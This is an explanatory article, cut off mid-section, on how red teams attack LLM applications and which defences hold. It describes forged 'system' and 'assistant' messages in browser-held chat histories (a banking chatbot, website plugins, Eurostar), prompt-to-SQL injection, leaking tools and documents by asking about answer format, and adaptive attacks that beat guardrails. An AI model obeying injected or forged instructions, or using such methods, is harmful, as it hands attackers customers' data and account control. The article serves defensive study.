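# From LLM guardrails to databases and model settings: how red teams chain the access, and what stops them

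## The parts of an LLM application and the aims of a red team

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and computes, piece by piece, what text is likely to follow. It can do nothing else by itself, so companies that want it to answer customers' questions or issue refunds surround it with ordinary software, such as web pages, servers, databases, and code that carries messages between them. The model and this software together form an LLM application, and the software makes up most of it.

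A red team is made up of specialists who attack a system as an adversary would, with its owner's authorisation, and report what they reached. Red teams testing LLM applications once aimed mainly to make the model produce forbidden output. In published engagements, they now also report gaining access to the databases behind the application and to the stored prompts and settings that govern the model. Whether one kind of access leads to another depends on which component controls what, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

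### From browser to reply

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant on its website, and a logged-in customer asks it where her parcel is.

Her message starts in the browser, where she controls everything, even data the page gives her no way to edit. For example, if the page keeps the conversation so far and sends it with each new message, she can alter that record before it leaves her machine. Checks that run in the browser are therefore useful to honest users, but they can't enforce limits on what anyone may do.

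The request arrives at the shop's API (application programming interface), the set of addresses at which the shop's servers accept requests from programs. The content still comes from the customer, but the shop's code now handles it and makes the first important check, which is whether the request carries a valid login and whose login it is. Much depends later on whether the code passes the customer's identity on with the request.

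The next part is the *orchestrator*, the application code that assembles prompts, calls the model and carries out the actions it requests. The reference architecture for such applications in NIST (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes an orchestration library along with the model, the outside data sources and the programs that the application can trigger. The shop's orchestrator first runs the message through an input filter, which only determines whether the message goes further. The filter may be a list of rules or a smaller model that classifies messages as acceptable or unacceptable. It is one kind of *guardrail*, which is any check meant to keep a model's inputs or outputs within policy.

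If the message passes, the orchestrator places the *system prompt* before it. The system prompt contains the shop's standing instructions, which tell the model to be polite, discuss only orders and returns, and look up only the current customer's orders. Only the shop should be able to change these instructions. The last instruction is text, not an enforced access rule, so it restricts the application only as far as the model's output complies with it.

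The model receives all this as one text and produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation (look up an order) and the values to use (the order number). The lookup happens only if the orchestrator executes the request, so the orchestrator is the natural place to check that the order belongs to the customer whose login the API verified. If the developers left that check out, the model's output serves as the authorisation, even though the customer's input influenced that output.

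The database runs the query under an account that often belongs to the application rather than the customer, and it checks only what that account may do. If the account can read every order, the query can fetch any customer's order. The orchestrator then passes the returned rows into the model's input. The shop owns the database but doesn't fully control its contents, because customers typed the delivery notes, reviews and reasons for returns. An input filter that examines only chat messages doesn't check this text.

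Finally, the model writes a reply, an output filter checks it for content such as abuse or card numbers, and the browser displays it. The filter controls what the customer reads, but it runs too late to undo a refund.

### Jailbreaks, injections and deputies

A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to produce what its training or policy forbids. For example, a customer presents a request as fiction, and the assistant writes insults that it would otherwise refuse to write. *Prompt injection* is text that a model wrongly treats as instructions. In direct injection, the user types the text. A customer might write that the refund limit no longer applies to her, and the model then requests a refund that the system prompt rules out. In indirect injection, the text arrives in retrieved data. A stranger might plant an instruction in a product review, and the assistant then follows it when somebody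 else asks about the product.

Specialists disagree on how to separate these terms. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its risk list entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. NIST treats both jailbreaks and direct injections as "direct prompting attacks". The software developer Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, insists that injection and jailbreaking are different. His distinction is more useful for tracing an attack through an application because it separates the effect on what the model writes (jailbreaking) from the effect on whose instructions the application carries out (injection), although one message can do both.

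Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. *SQL injection*, a flaw much older than language models, lets input act as part of a command instead of as data. For example, if the shop's order search pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, a specially written "order number" can bring back everyone's orders. In *prompt-to-SQL injection*, a prompt injection causes the model to write the harmful query, and the application runs it.

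A *confused deputy* is a component that has been tricked into using its legitimate privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, a customer who may read only his own orders gets the assistant, which may read all orders, to fetch his neighbour's. The usual remedy is *least privilege*, which means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about parcels would get an account that can read delivery dates but cannot read card numbers or change prices.

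*AI Security*, by the consultancy Security Research Labs (SRLabs), illustrates how far practice can stray from that principle by comparing what a support assistant needs with what its account allows. The assistant needs to read the ticket that the user opened and search the public help articles. Its account can also access every other ticket, the internal wiki and the user administration interface, and it holds a directory token that works outside the application. An attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection could use all of this access. SRLabs calls the comparison illustrative and bases it on the general pattern of its findings, not on one client, so it doesn't show how common such accounts are.

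### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

SQL injection has a complete remedy, the *parameterised query*. The developer writes the command with a gap in it and passes the visitor's input separately, as a value for the gap. The database engine never interprets that value as an instruction, whatever it contains. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for a similar interface for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture.

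The difficulty comes from how a model processes text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a single table that assigns it a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so the word "refund" gets the same embedding in the shop's system prompt as in a stranger's review. Successive layers then combine the numbers from different positions, so both the system prompt and the review contribute to the model's next token, which may be a word of the reply or the beginning of a tool call. The model's developers insert tags that label passages as system text, user text or tool output, but these tags are part of the same stream of tokens. The model learns in training how the tags should affect its output, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

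Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. Suppose a detector sees only the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted source. The total variation distance (TV) between the numbers for trusted text and those for untrusted text runs from 0 (the two have the same distribution) to 1 (they never overlap). If both kinds of text are equally common, the best possible detector errs with probability ½(1 − TV). At a TV of 0.9, it gets one guess in twenty wrong on average, and the error probability reaches zero only when TV is exactly 1.

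The raw embeddings certainly overlap, because operators and strangers use the same words. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that there is also an overlap in the later layers, where context has altered the numbers. They point out that successful attacks on real models are consistent with this assumption. Their result therefore rules out a guarantee that rests on the model alone, but it does not measure how often a particular model will fail.

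*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures this effect. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only the trace that the tags leave. They then applied it to a conversation in the model gpt-oss-20b and found that style outweighed the tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. The degree of confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make *agents* (models that carry out tasks with tools) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest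 to 70% where it was highest.

Models differ in how well they separate instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposes scoring this by placing the same extra text once among the instructions and once among the data, then comparing the outputs. A model that doesn't distinguish the two responds identically and scores zero. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an experimental architecture that gives instructions and data different embeddings by rotating those of the data. It achieves better separation scores even without special safety training, which weakens the claim that the problem is inherent in language models. However, the separation is still weaker than what a parameterised query provides.

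Security people and those who build filters disagree about how much the shortfall matters. Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a defence which works 99% of the time is good enough because no security fix is perfect. He replies that parameterised queries do protect him completely. Arithmetic supports his position. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

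In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison between the two flaws dangerous. NIST makes that comparison, tracing both flaws to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The two positions are compatible, because NIST is explaining what causes the flaws, while David C is discussing how to deal with them. He argues that an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so developers should limit what it can do once confused. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) likewise puts the policy checks on tools outside the model, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says delimiters and role labels are of some use but do not form a hard security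 boundary. The theorem of Pant and colleagues does not rule out this solution, because it does not apply where a mechanism outside the model authorises the tool calls. In the shop's assistant, the orchestrator and the database are that mechanism.

### What the testers are looking for

Security bodies have changed their definitions as LLM applications have developed. In 2023, according to SC Media, OWASP closely linked prompt injection to jailbreaks, in which users trick a system into saying what its policies forbid. By 2025, OWASP distinguished direct from indirect injection. That same year, NIST listed misusing tools and running the attacker's own SQL queries on the backend among the goals of a direct attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that "excessive agency", which means letting a model do more than its task needs,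 rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list.

OWASP (2026) says the same edition is based on thousands of real incidents, yet prompt injection, which practitioners rank first, would not make the top ten by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers mostly have easier ways in. SRLabs reports that in the deployments it has tested, the easiest way in was an ordinary flaw, either a debugging page left on or an account with too many rights.

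A reader of such findings needs to know what kind of test produced them. In an *authorised engagement*, the owner hires the testers, agrees the scope with them and may give them access to the system's internals. SRLabs tests first as an ordinary user, then with knowledge of the prompts and tools, then with the source code. A flaw that only the source code revealed is real, but an outsider might never have found it. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws within a published scope. Under a *disclosure policy*, the owner states in advance what outsiders may test and how they should report flaws, usually without payment. A *content-safety test* checks whether the model will produce forbidden text, and its result is a transcript. SRLabs declines work that is mainly content-safety testing. It follows model-level attacks until they cause a real action because, it says, odd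 output on its own "is not a vulnerability".

Harmful text can be a problem in itself, for example when a shop's assistant insults customers. But it is a different problem from unauthorised access, and a jailbreak transcript is not evidence that anyone could read a customer's order.

### Three routes

Access can spread between the chat window, the database and the model's behaviour along three routes.

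One route leads through the model to the database. The attacker's text shapes the model's output, the orchestrator turns that output into a query or another tool call, and the database runs the query with the application's privileges. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) stresses that the flaw on this route is usually in a component that accepts model output without checking it, and that the model carries the attacker's influence to that component.

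Another route bypasses the model and reaches the database directly, through an unprotected API endpoint, a forgotten administration page or an ordinary SQL injection vulnerability. Guardrails on the model can't stop this kind of attack.

In the remaining route, an attacker uses access to a data store to change the model's behaviour. Applications store their *model settings*, meaning the system prompts, the choice of model, its parameters, the guardrail rules and the list of tools. Many also store documents and memories that the orchestrator later feeds to the model. Anyone who can write to these stores may gain *model control*, the ability to change how the application's model behaves, for one session or for all users. NIST uses the term more narrowly, for an attacker who can modify the model's parameters. Changing a stored system prompt does not require that access. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian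 describe an example they constructed rather than observed in the wild, in which a forged request from a logged-in user's browser plants text in an assistant's memory. The text then influences the model whenever the application retrieves it.

One route can lead to another. If the shop keeps its system prompts in the same database as its orders, and an attacker who bypassed the model has reached an account that can write as well as read, the attacker can change the model's instructions. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, and listing two routes in a report does not show that one led to the other. For example, *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes both a SQL injection and a forged chat history in one banking chatbot but does not state that either depended on the other. To establish a chain, a report has to show that the later step used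 something gained in the earlier one, such as a credential or the right to write to a table. SRLabs does this for an assistant whose exposed debugging mode led to administrative credentials, which led to the identity tokens that the assistant held, without any contact with the model.

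## What guardrails check and why red teams get past them

The shop's assistant can have three kinds of guardrail: the developer's training of the model to refuse some requests, the shop's own rules in the system prompt, and separate filters that check the text going in and out. All three work on text, but whether a customer may see a particular order depends on a login and a row in a database. A customer can make claims about these in a message, and the guardrails can't verify them from the text alone.

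### Trained refusals

To train a model to refuse, a developer collects requests that it should decline and adjusts the model until it is likely to decline them. The trained model refuses when its input as a whole makes a refusal likely. It doesn't check requests against a list of forbidden topics, so rewording a request that it refused can get it to comply.

The model's training ended before the customer placed her order, so its training data can't show which order belongs to which customer. If a user claims to work in the shop's fraud department, the model can't check that. The orchestrator can add the customer number from the verified login to the prompt, but the model then receives the number as text, just like the user's claim.

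IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* covers an August 2026 analysis by Cisco Talos, a threat-intelligence team, of prompts that real attackers had used on tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Most of the time, the attackers simply said they had permission, and the model complied. Stricter training would create its own problem because, as Nick Biasini of Talos points out, professional testers and people handling a break-in need the same help as criminals.

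### Rules in the system prompt

The shop knows its business better than the model's developer does, so it can write more specific rules, such as one that forbids the assistant to discuss another customer's order. But the model that must follow these rules also reads any message meant to override them, and no separate component checks its replies against the rules.

SRLabs notes that system prompts often contain security rules, such as a ban on showing raw database entries. Such a ban does not remove the database account's permission to read those entries. In one SRLabs engagement, an unprotected server page displayed the whole system prompt, so the testers could read the rules without getting past any guardrail.

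### Input and output filters

An input filter checks only the incoming message. Its pattern rules catch known wordings, and a classifier can also catch similar ones. Neither can determine whether the user is allowed to see the information they request. For example, "Where is order 4417?" looks harmless whether or not the order belongs to the person asking.

An output filter checks only the reply, so it can't determine whether a delivery address in it belongs to the customer reading it. A developer could give the filter the verified customer number and a list of that customer's orders, but the filter would then be performing an access check, which is better done before the query runs.

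### 130 refusals and then a leak

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a red team engagement in which the security company Quarkslab attacked a client's customer-support assistant in the client's pre-release test environment. The assistant ran on LangChain, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, document search and other agents. Because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, the testers sent series of prompts with an automated tool, then repeated the promising ones by hand in fresh sessions until they worked reliably.

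They made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 all asked the assistant, in one form or another, to reveal something about itself, and none of them worked. The testers then changed their approach and specified the format of the answer instead. Attempt 130 failed too, and attempt 131 produced the first leak. The system prompt held throughout, but the testers obtained:

- the names of the agents behind the assistant and of the router that passes questions to them
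- the tools that the assistant could call, with the arguments it sent to them
- the output of its safety classifier
- retrieved documents with their metadata, including internal procedures written for support staff.

A short script then collected the knowledge base subject by subject. All of the leaks happened because no component kept internal data out of replies. The guardrail in the system prompt covered questions about the assistant, but the requests that worked did not ask any. The classifier had evidently run, since its verdict was among the leaked data.

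El Yadini's list would help an attacker because tool names and arguments show which operations the application can perform. It doesn't include other customers' records or any ability to change data.

To protect the client, El Yadini demonstrates the method on a reconstructed assistant for a fictional health insurer. The assistant has five agents, four tools and four fictional procedures. It runs on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini because Quarkslab doesn't know which model the client uses. El Yadini says this simpler system shows how the method works but not how often it succeeds. The count from the engagement isn't a success rate either, because the testers changed their method along the way.

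### Checking the answer

El Yadini argues that a guardrail in the system prompt checks the question but not the answer, and that filtering the output is therefore the only lasting fix. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) say output filtering should work better because users can phrase a request in unlimited ways, while the developer can list the secrets that must never appear in a reply.

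Text that never enters the model's input can't leak from it, so developers can keep classifier verdicts out of the prompt. Deep and colleagues recommend the same for credentials. But an assistant that answers from documents has to receive some of them, so the developer must restrict the search, check the answer, or do both.

Deep and colleagues tested the idea by hiding three secrets in the system prompt of one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and having another copy try to extract them. The attacking model made ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, revising them after each round based on the replies. The researchers scored each leak from 0 to 1 and counted a defence as broken at 0.9.

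| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Pattern rules and a classifier on the input | broken in round 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | broken in round 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | broken in round 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | broken in round 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | broken in round 277 |
| All of these together | only fragments leaked in 500 rounds |
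| Output filter, alone or with all of these | no recorded leak in 500 rounds |

Three runs of 5,000 attacks each against the output filter alone produced no recorded leak. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring use nearly the same test. The filter blocks any reply that contains a piece of the system prompt. The scoring counts a leak only if the reply contains a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt. If a paraphrased or encoded secret got past the filter, the scoring would miss it too. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses such leaks. Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

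Exact matching also limits an output filter to protecting fixed strings that no user should ever receive, such as credentials and internal labels. The filter can't keep customers' records apart, because the customer who placed an order should be able to see it and other customers shouldn't.

### The arithmetic of repetition

An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

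1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is the 63% mentioned earlier for 100 attempts and about 87% for 200. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *p* for Quarkslab's target. If a better filter reduced *p* to 0.1%, the chance of a success in 200 attempts would fall to 18%. The shop would get the same result by keeping the old filter and locking the attacker out after 20 attempts. Limiting attempts can therefore help as much as a tenfold improvement in the filter.

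Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose half of all assistants fail on 2% of attempts and the other half never fail. The average is still 1%, but 200 attempts now succeed against only about 49% of assistants, because repetition doesn't help against the half that never fail. Repetition may also not help when every attempt uses the same approach. The first 129 requests in Quarkslab's engagement shared one, and if it was hopeless against this assistant, another thousand like them might have failed too.

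Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. Help Net Security's *Scenario* (2026) describes a free testing tool from the company LangWatch in which the attacking model keeps a record of every failed attempt, while the tool wipes the target's memory between attempts. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, leak scores stayed near zero for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. After 25 rounds, the worst leak from the prompt with security rules at both ends had scored 0.05, so a short test would have made that defence look sound.

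### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Researchers often test guardrails against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, using several kinds of automated optimisation and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

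Every type of guardrail did badly. Two methods that add markers or reminders to the prompt had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded in over 95% of cases. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four separate detectors failed in more than 90% of cases, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed in 71%. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

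These percentages give the share of test cases in which the attacker found a working attack after many tries, so they are not values of *p*. Nasr and colleagues also assumed ample computing power and, for the detectors, gave the search a confidence score after each try, which a customer in a chat window wouldn't see. They tested whether a defence could be broken and did not measure how much effort that took.

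Newer work also finds that attacks get past these defences, though less often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested three of the 12 defences, PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and MELON, with attacks that could observe only the outcome of each attempt. It reports success rates of up to 50.0%, while Nasr and colleagues reached at least 71% against each of the three. Measured robustness evidently depends a great deal on who is attacking and what they can observe. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues that got past all eight indirect-injection defences it tested, in more than half of cases.

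*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a better result for a new defence. Its developers tried to confuse it with standard injection patterns and found none that reliably worked. When they reworded attacks to evade its database of known attacks, its overall detection rate rose. However, they relied on known patterns and on synonyms from a small model, so the test was much weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues recommend.

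The largest recent measurement of trained refusals alone comes from the network company Cisco. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models without system prompts or product filters. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the 15 models together received 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt from turn to turn. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and attacks in conversations succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% in conversations, and the rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% to 73.35%.

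Amazon's three Nova models were exceptions and did better in conversations. Nova 2 Lite's rate fell from 34.05% to 7.89%, the lowest conversational rate in the group. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut its conversational rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. Conley and Chang conclude that a model's score on single prompts doesn't reliably predict how it will do in a conversation. Their figures don't predict how often a deployed assistant will fail, because the researchers deliberately included difficult prompts and tested the models without the rest of the application. Much of the test also covered harmful content, such as hate speech, rather than access to data.

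### What guardrails are still good for

Guardrails make attacks take more attempts. With no defence, the model in the experiment by Deep and colleagues disclosed everything by round 9, or within 90 messages. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the attacker needed about 2,770 messages. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, the worst leak in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10. A single complete secret would have scored 0.30, so no complete secret got out. That is a better result than their statement that every defence relying on the model "eventually broke" suggests. But the experiment tested one attacker against one model, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well.

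Guardrails also stop casual abuse. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and the prompts Talos collected suggest such attacks are common.

A blocked message can also raise an alert. If one customer of the shop triggers 130 refusals in an afternoon, somebody should look at the account. Biasini advises companies to record prompts and responses so that they can reconstruct what happened. However, Nasr and colleagues report that many of the successful attacks looked so ordinary that detectors could catch them only by blocking far more harmless messages. If the shop receives 10,000 harmless messages a day and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, it turns away 100 a day.

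Whether an attacker's text can influence a check's verdict matters more than where the check runs. Cisco concludes from its tests that protection has to move outside the model, and it sells a product for that purpose. But a classifier outside the model is usually another learned model, with the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues measured. A fixed comparison of customer numbers gives the same result however the customer words the request. Either kind of check fails if an attacker can edit the stored settings that define it.

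### What a bypass yields

Rogerio Chaves of LangWatch told Help Net Security that jailbreaking is "mostly a PR problem" and that the serious risk is a compromised agent with access to databases or financial tools. He has a testing tool to promote, but published red-team engagements support the distinction.

Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two applications that the consultancy's testers manipulated. At an online pharmacy, they got past an input filter and made the assistant, which only answered questions, give inaccurate information about drugs. This could harm a patient, but Kroll doesn't report that it gave the testers access to the database. At a retailer that let the model's output trigger a payment, a doctored invoice image led the application to approve a refund without the usual manual review.

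Sometimes a bypass becomes serious only when combined with other flaws. In June 2026, Quarkslab published an account of a separate engagement in which its testers manipulated a model's reply so that it ran code in the browser, but at first only in their own conversation. Chaining this with other misconfigurations in the web application helped them reach other users and, according to Quarkslab, take over an administrator's account.

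A customer who gets past every guardrail on the shop's assistant may be able to read whatever is in the model's input and influence what it writes, including its tool calls. The orchestrator and the database account still determine whether he can also see his neighbour's order.

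## Forged conversation history in a banking chatbot

In June 2026 Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, described a red team engagement against a banking chatbot that was not yet in production. The testers took control of a database server and got the model to let them make unauthorised changes to accounts.

### What Mandiant reported

Daniels and Muneer of Mandiant report that the team quickly found an exposed API endpoint that allowed SQL injection and remote control of the database server. The testers also intercepted the chat history, which the browser sent back to the server as JSON, an editable text format. They added false messages labelled "system", the label for the operator's instructions. The model treated the false history as real and departed from its original instructions, and the testers could then change accounts without authorisation.

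Anyone can intercept their own browser's traffic with ordinary tools, so the testers could have forged the history without touching the database. Control of the database might have helped them, perhaps by showing how the application formats its messages, but Daniels and Muneer don't mention this. Six days later, a Google community manager wrote in *Why Securing the Prompt is Only the Beginning of AI Application Security* (matthewnichols, 2026) that the testers intercepted the chat history "by uncovering an exposed API endpoint", without mentioning SQL injection. The accounts may differ because the same endpoint accepted both the chat history and the input that reached the database, or because the summary is imprecise. Neither post shows that the testers used anything from the database to forge the messages, so the evidence supports only that they found two flaws in the same engagement.

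The posts also omit the model's name and the number of attempts the forgery took. "Account changes" could mean a new nickname or a higher transfer limit, on a tester's own account or somebody else's. Daniels and Muneer rate the chatbot's security as low to moderate and call it typical of rapidly built prototypes, so the case is weak evidence about systems that banks have finished and released. They refer readers to a longer report, *Secure Development of Generative AI Applications*, which Google Cloud offers in return for contact details. Its public description mentions lessons from red team assessments but adds nothing about the bank.

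### How a label gives a customer the operator's authority

A chat model keeps no memory between calls. To give it the context for a customer's third message, the application has to resend the first two messages and the model's replies to them. Each message has a role label, which is "system", "user", "tool" or, for the model's replies, "assistant".

Developers train models to give these labels different weight, an approach called the *instruction hierarchy*. When a user message contradicts a system message, the model should follow the system message. This training helps only if the labels are right. If the server copies them from the browser, a customer can label their own instruction "system" and have the model give it the same weight as the bank's instructions. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, note that the forger has to change only one token.

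A customer can forge an earlier "assistant" message that confirms his identity. The model then continues a conversation in which that check appears to have happened.

Daniels and Muneer call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection, while Kaya and colleagues call it direct. "Direct" fits better because the attacker is the user.

### Eight plugins with the same flaw

Other developers also trusted the browser. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made website add-ons used mostly by small organisations, and found them on more than 10,000 sites. Eight of the plugins, running on about 8,000 of those sites, took the conversation history from the browser without checking it. Seven accepted forged system and assistant messages, and the eighth accepted only forged assistant messages. Site owners were unlikely to notice because the plugins' dashboards did not display the forged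 messages.

The researchers tested the flaw on 300 randomly chosen live sites that used the most popular plugin. When they asked the chatbot directly for its system prompt, they got it 1% of the time. A forged system message raised this to 56%, and a forged assistant message raised it to 55%. They didn't have the real prompts to compare, so they judged by hand whether a reply looked like a system prompt.

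They also built a replica of such a chatbot and ran each attack ten times on each of 11 models. Only the five OpenAI models accepted additional system messages, so all three labels can be compared only on those models. The figures below are averages for these five, with a system prompt that forbade tasks outside the chatbot's role.

| Attacker's aim | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
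|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| Write program code | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Post a malicious link to a company-wide channel | 40% | 34% | 0% |

The last aim is closest to the bank case because it requires a tool call, but the average combines very different results. With a forged system message, GPT-4o posted the link in all ten runs and GPT-4o mini in none. Mandiant doesn't name the bank's model, so we can't tell from these figures how easy the forgery was in the bank's case.

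Kaya and colleagues notified the developers of all eight plugins in October 2024. The maker of the most popular one had moved message handling to its servers by December. Another developer said some of its customers' workflows depend on modifying messages. Its plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts the message. The other six had not fixed the flaw when the study appeared.

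### Eurostar's chatbot checked only the latest message

The train operator Eurostar went further than these plugins by attaching signatures to messages. Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners found a way around the signatures, reported it under Eurostar's disclosure policy in June 2025, and published it that December. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), he found the flaws during routine testing that Eurostar had not commissioned.

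Willing (2025), in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, quotes Donald's account at length. The browser sent the whole conversation with every message. A guardrail checked the newest message, and the server signed it if it passed. But the server verified only the newest message's signature, so Donald could send a harmless latest message and rewrite the earlier ones, which went to the model unchecked.

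The altered history got Donald past the guardrail, which let him use a prompt injection to make the model reveal its name and system prompt. He also used the injection to make the model return HTML, the code of web pages, which the chat window displayed without removing unsafe content. The HTML could have run a script, but only in his own browser. Donald also found that the server accepted arbitrary text as conversation and message identifiers. He thought an attacker might use this to place a script in another customer's chat, but he did not test the idea.

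The flaws in Eurostar's chatbot did not expose customer records. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that Eurostar had not connected its customer database to the chatbot, and that the researchers did not try to reach other people's conversations. Forged history worked against both Eurostar's chatbot and the bank's, but the consequences differed because the bank's chatbot could change accounts.

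It is unclear whether Eurostar has fixed everything. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but in the same article quotes Donald as saying that the security firm still didn't know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

### Keeping the history on the server

The simplest remedy is for the server to store the conversation. The browser then sends only the new text and a session identifier, so the customer has no role labels to edit. The server labels the text "user", adds it to the stored history, and puts the system prompt at the start. Kaya and colleagues recommend either this or a model provider's own feature for storing conversations.

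The server also has to check that the session belongs to the logged-in customer. Otherwise, one customer could supply another's session identifier and continue that person's conversation.

Daniels and Muneer advise developers to drop any privileged system message that arrives from the user interface. This is sensible, but a filter that looks only for the word "system" is too narrow, because forged assistant messages worked almost as well as forged system messages on the 300 live sites. It is safer to accept only one new message per turn from the browser and have the server always label it "user".

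If the history is moved to the server, attackers may target it there. Mandiant's testers controlled the bank's database server, so if the application had stored its conversations on it, they might have been able to use the SQL injection to forge the history. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) therefore treats the stored history as something an attacker may be able to write to, and recommends checking it before every call to the model.

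### A code that covers the whole conversation

Daniels and Muneer recommend an HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) for this check. An HMAC function computes a short code from a secret key and a text. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the right code for a new text. The server keeps the key where neither the browser nor the database can read it.

To protect a conversation, the server computes one code per turn, where a turn is a single message:

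*c*ᵢ = HMAC(key; session, *i*, roleᵢ, textᵢ, *c*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *i* is the turn number and *c*₀ is a fixed starting value. The server uses each code to compute the next, so *c*₃ depends on everything in turns 1 to 3. The server must also mark clearly where each field ends. Otherwise, the inputs for session 1, turn 23 and session 12, turn 3 both begin with "123". *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves, for a chain of nearly this form, that nobody without the key can alter an entry unnoticed except by forging a code.

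Suppose a conversation with the bank's chatbot has three turns:

1. Assistant: "How can I help?"
2. User: "Please raise my transfer limit to £5,000."
3. Assistant: "I can't change limits in this chat."

The server has sent the messages and their codes to the browser. When the customer writes again, the browser returns all of them, and the server recomputes every code. A customer who has edited the history gets these results:

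| Edit | Check of the codes |
|---|---|
| Turn 3 now grants the request | Fails, because *c*₃ doesn't match the new text |
| Turn 2 now has the label "system" | Fails, because *c*₂ covers the role |
| Turn 2 is missing | Fails, because *c*₃ covers the turn number and *c*₂ |
| Turns 2 and 3 have changed places | Fails for the same reason |
| A false system message follows turn 3 | Fails, because the customer can't compute its code |
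| The turns come from another session | Fails, because the codes cover the session |
| Turn 3 is missing | Passes |
| An old copy of the whole history replaces the current one | Passes |

The server also has to reject messages without a code and check every turn. If Eurostar's signatures had been chained this way, changing an early message would have invalidated the latest signature too.

Test results agree with the table. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with a similarly protected log by changing, deleting or reordering entries or by forging codes, and the check caught all of them. Giovanny and colleagues compared stored histories with a *digest*, a short fingerprint of the text, which they had saved after the previous turn. They caught all 126 alterations for each of the models they tested, with no false alarms. These perfect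 scores follow from the mathematics and don't depend on the choice of model, so they mainly show that the software worked as designed.

### Why cut and replayed histories still pass

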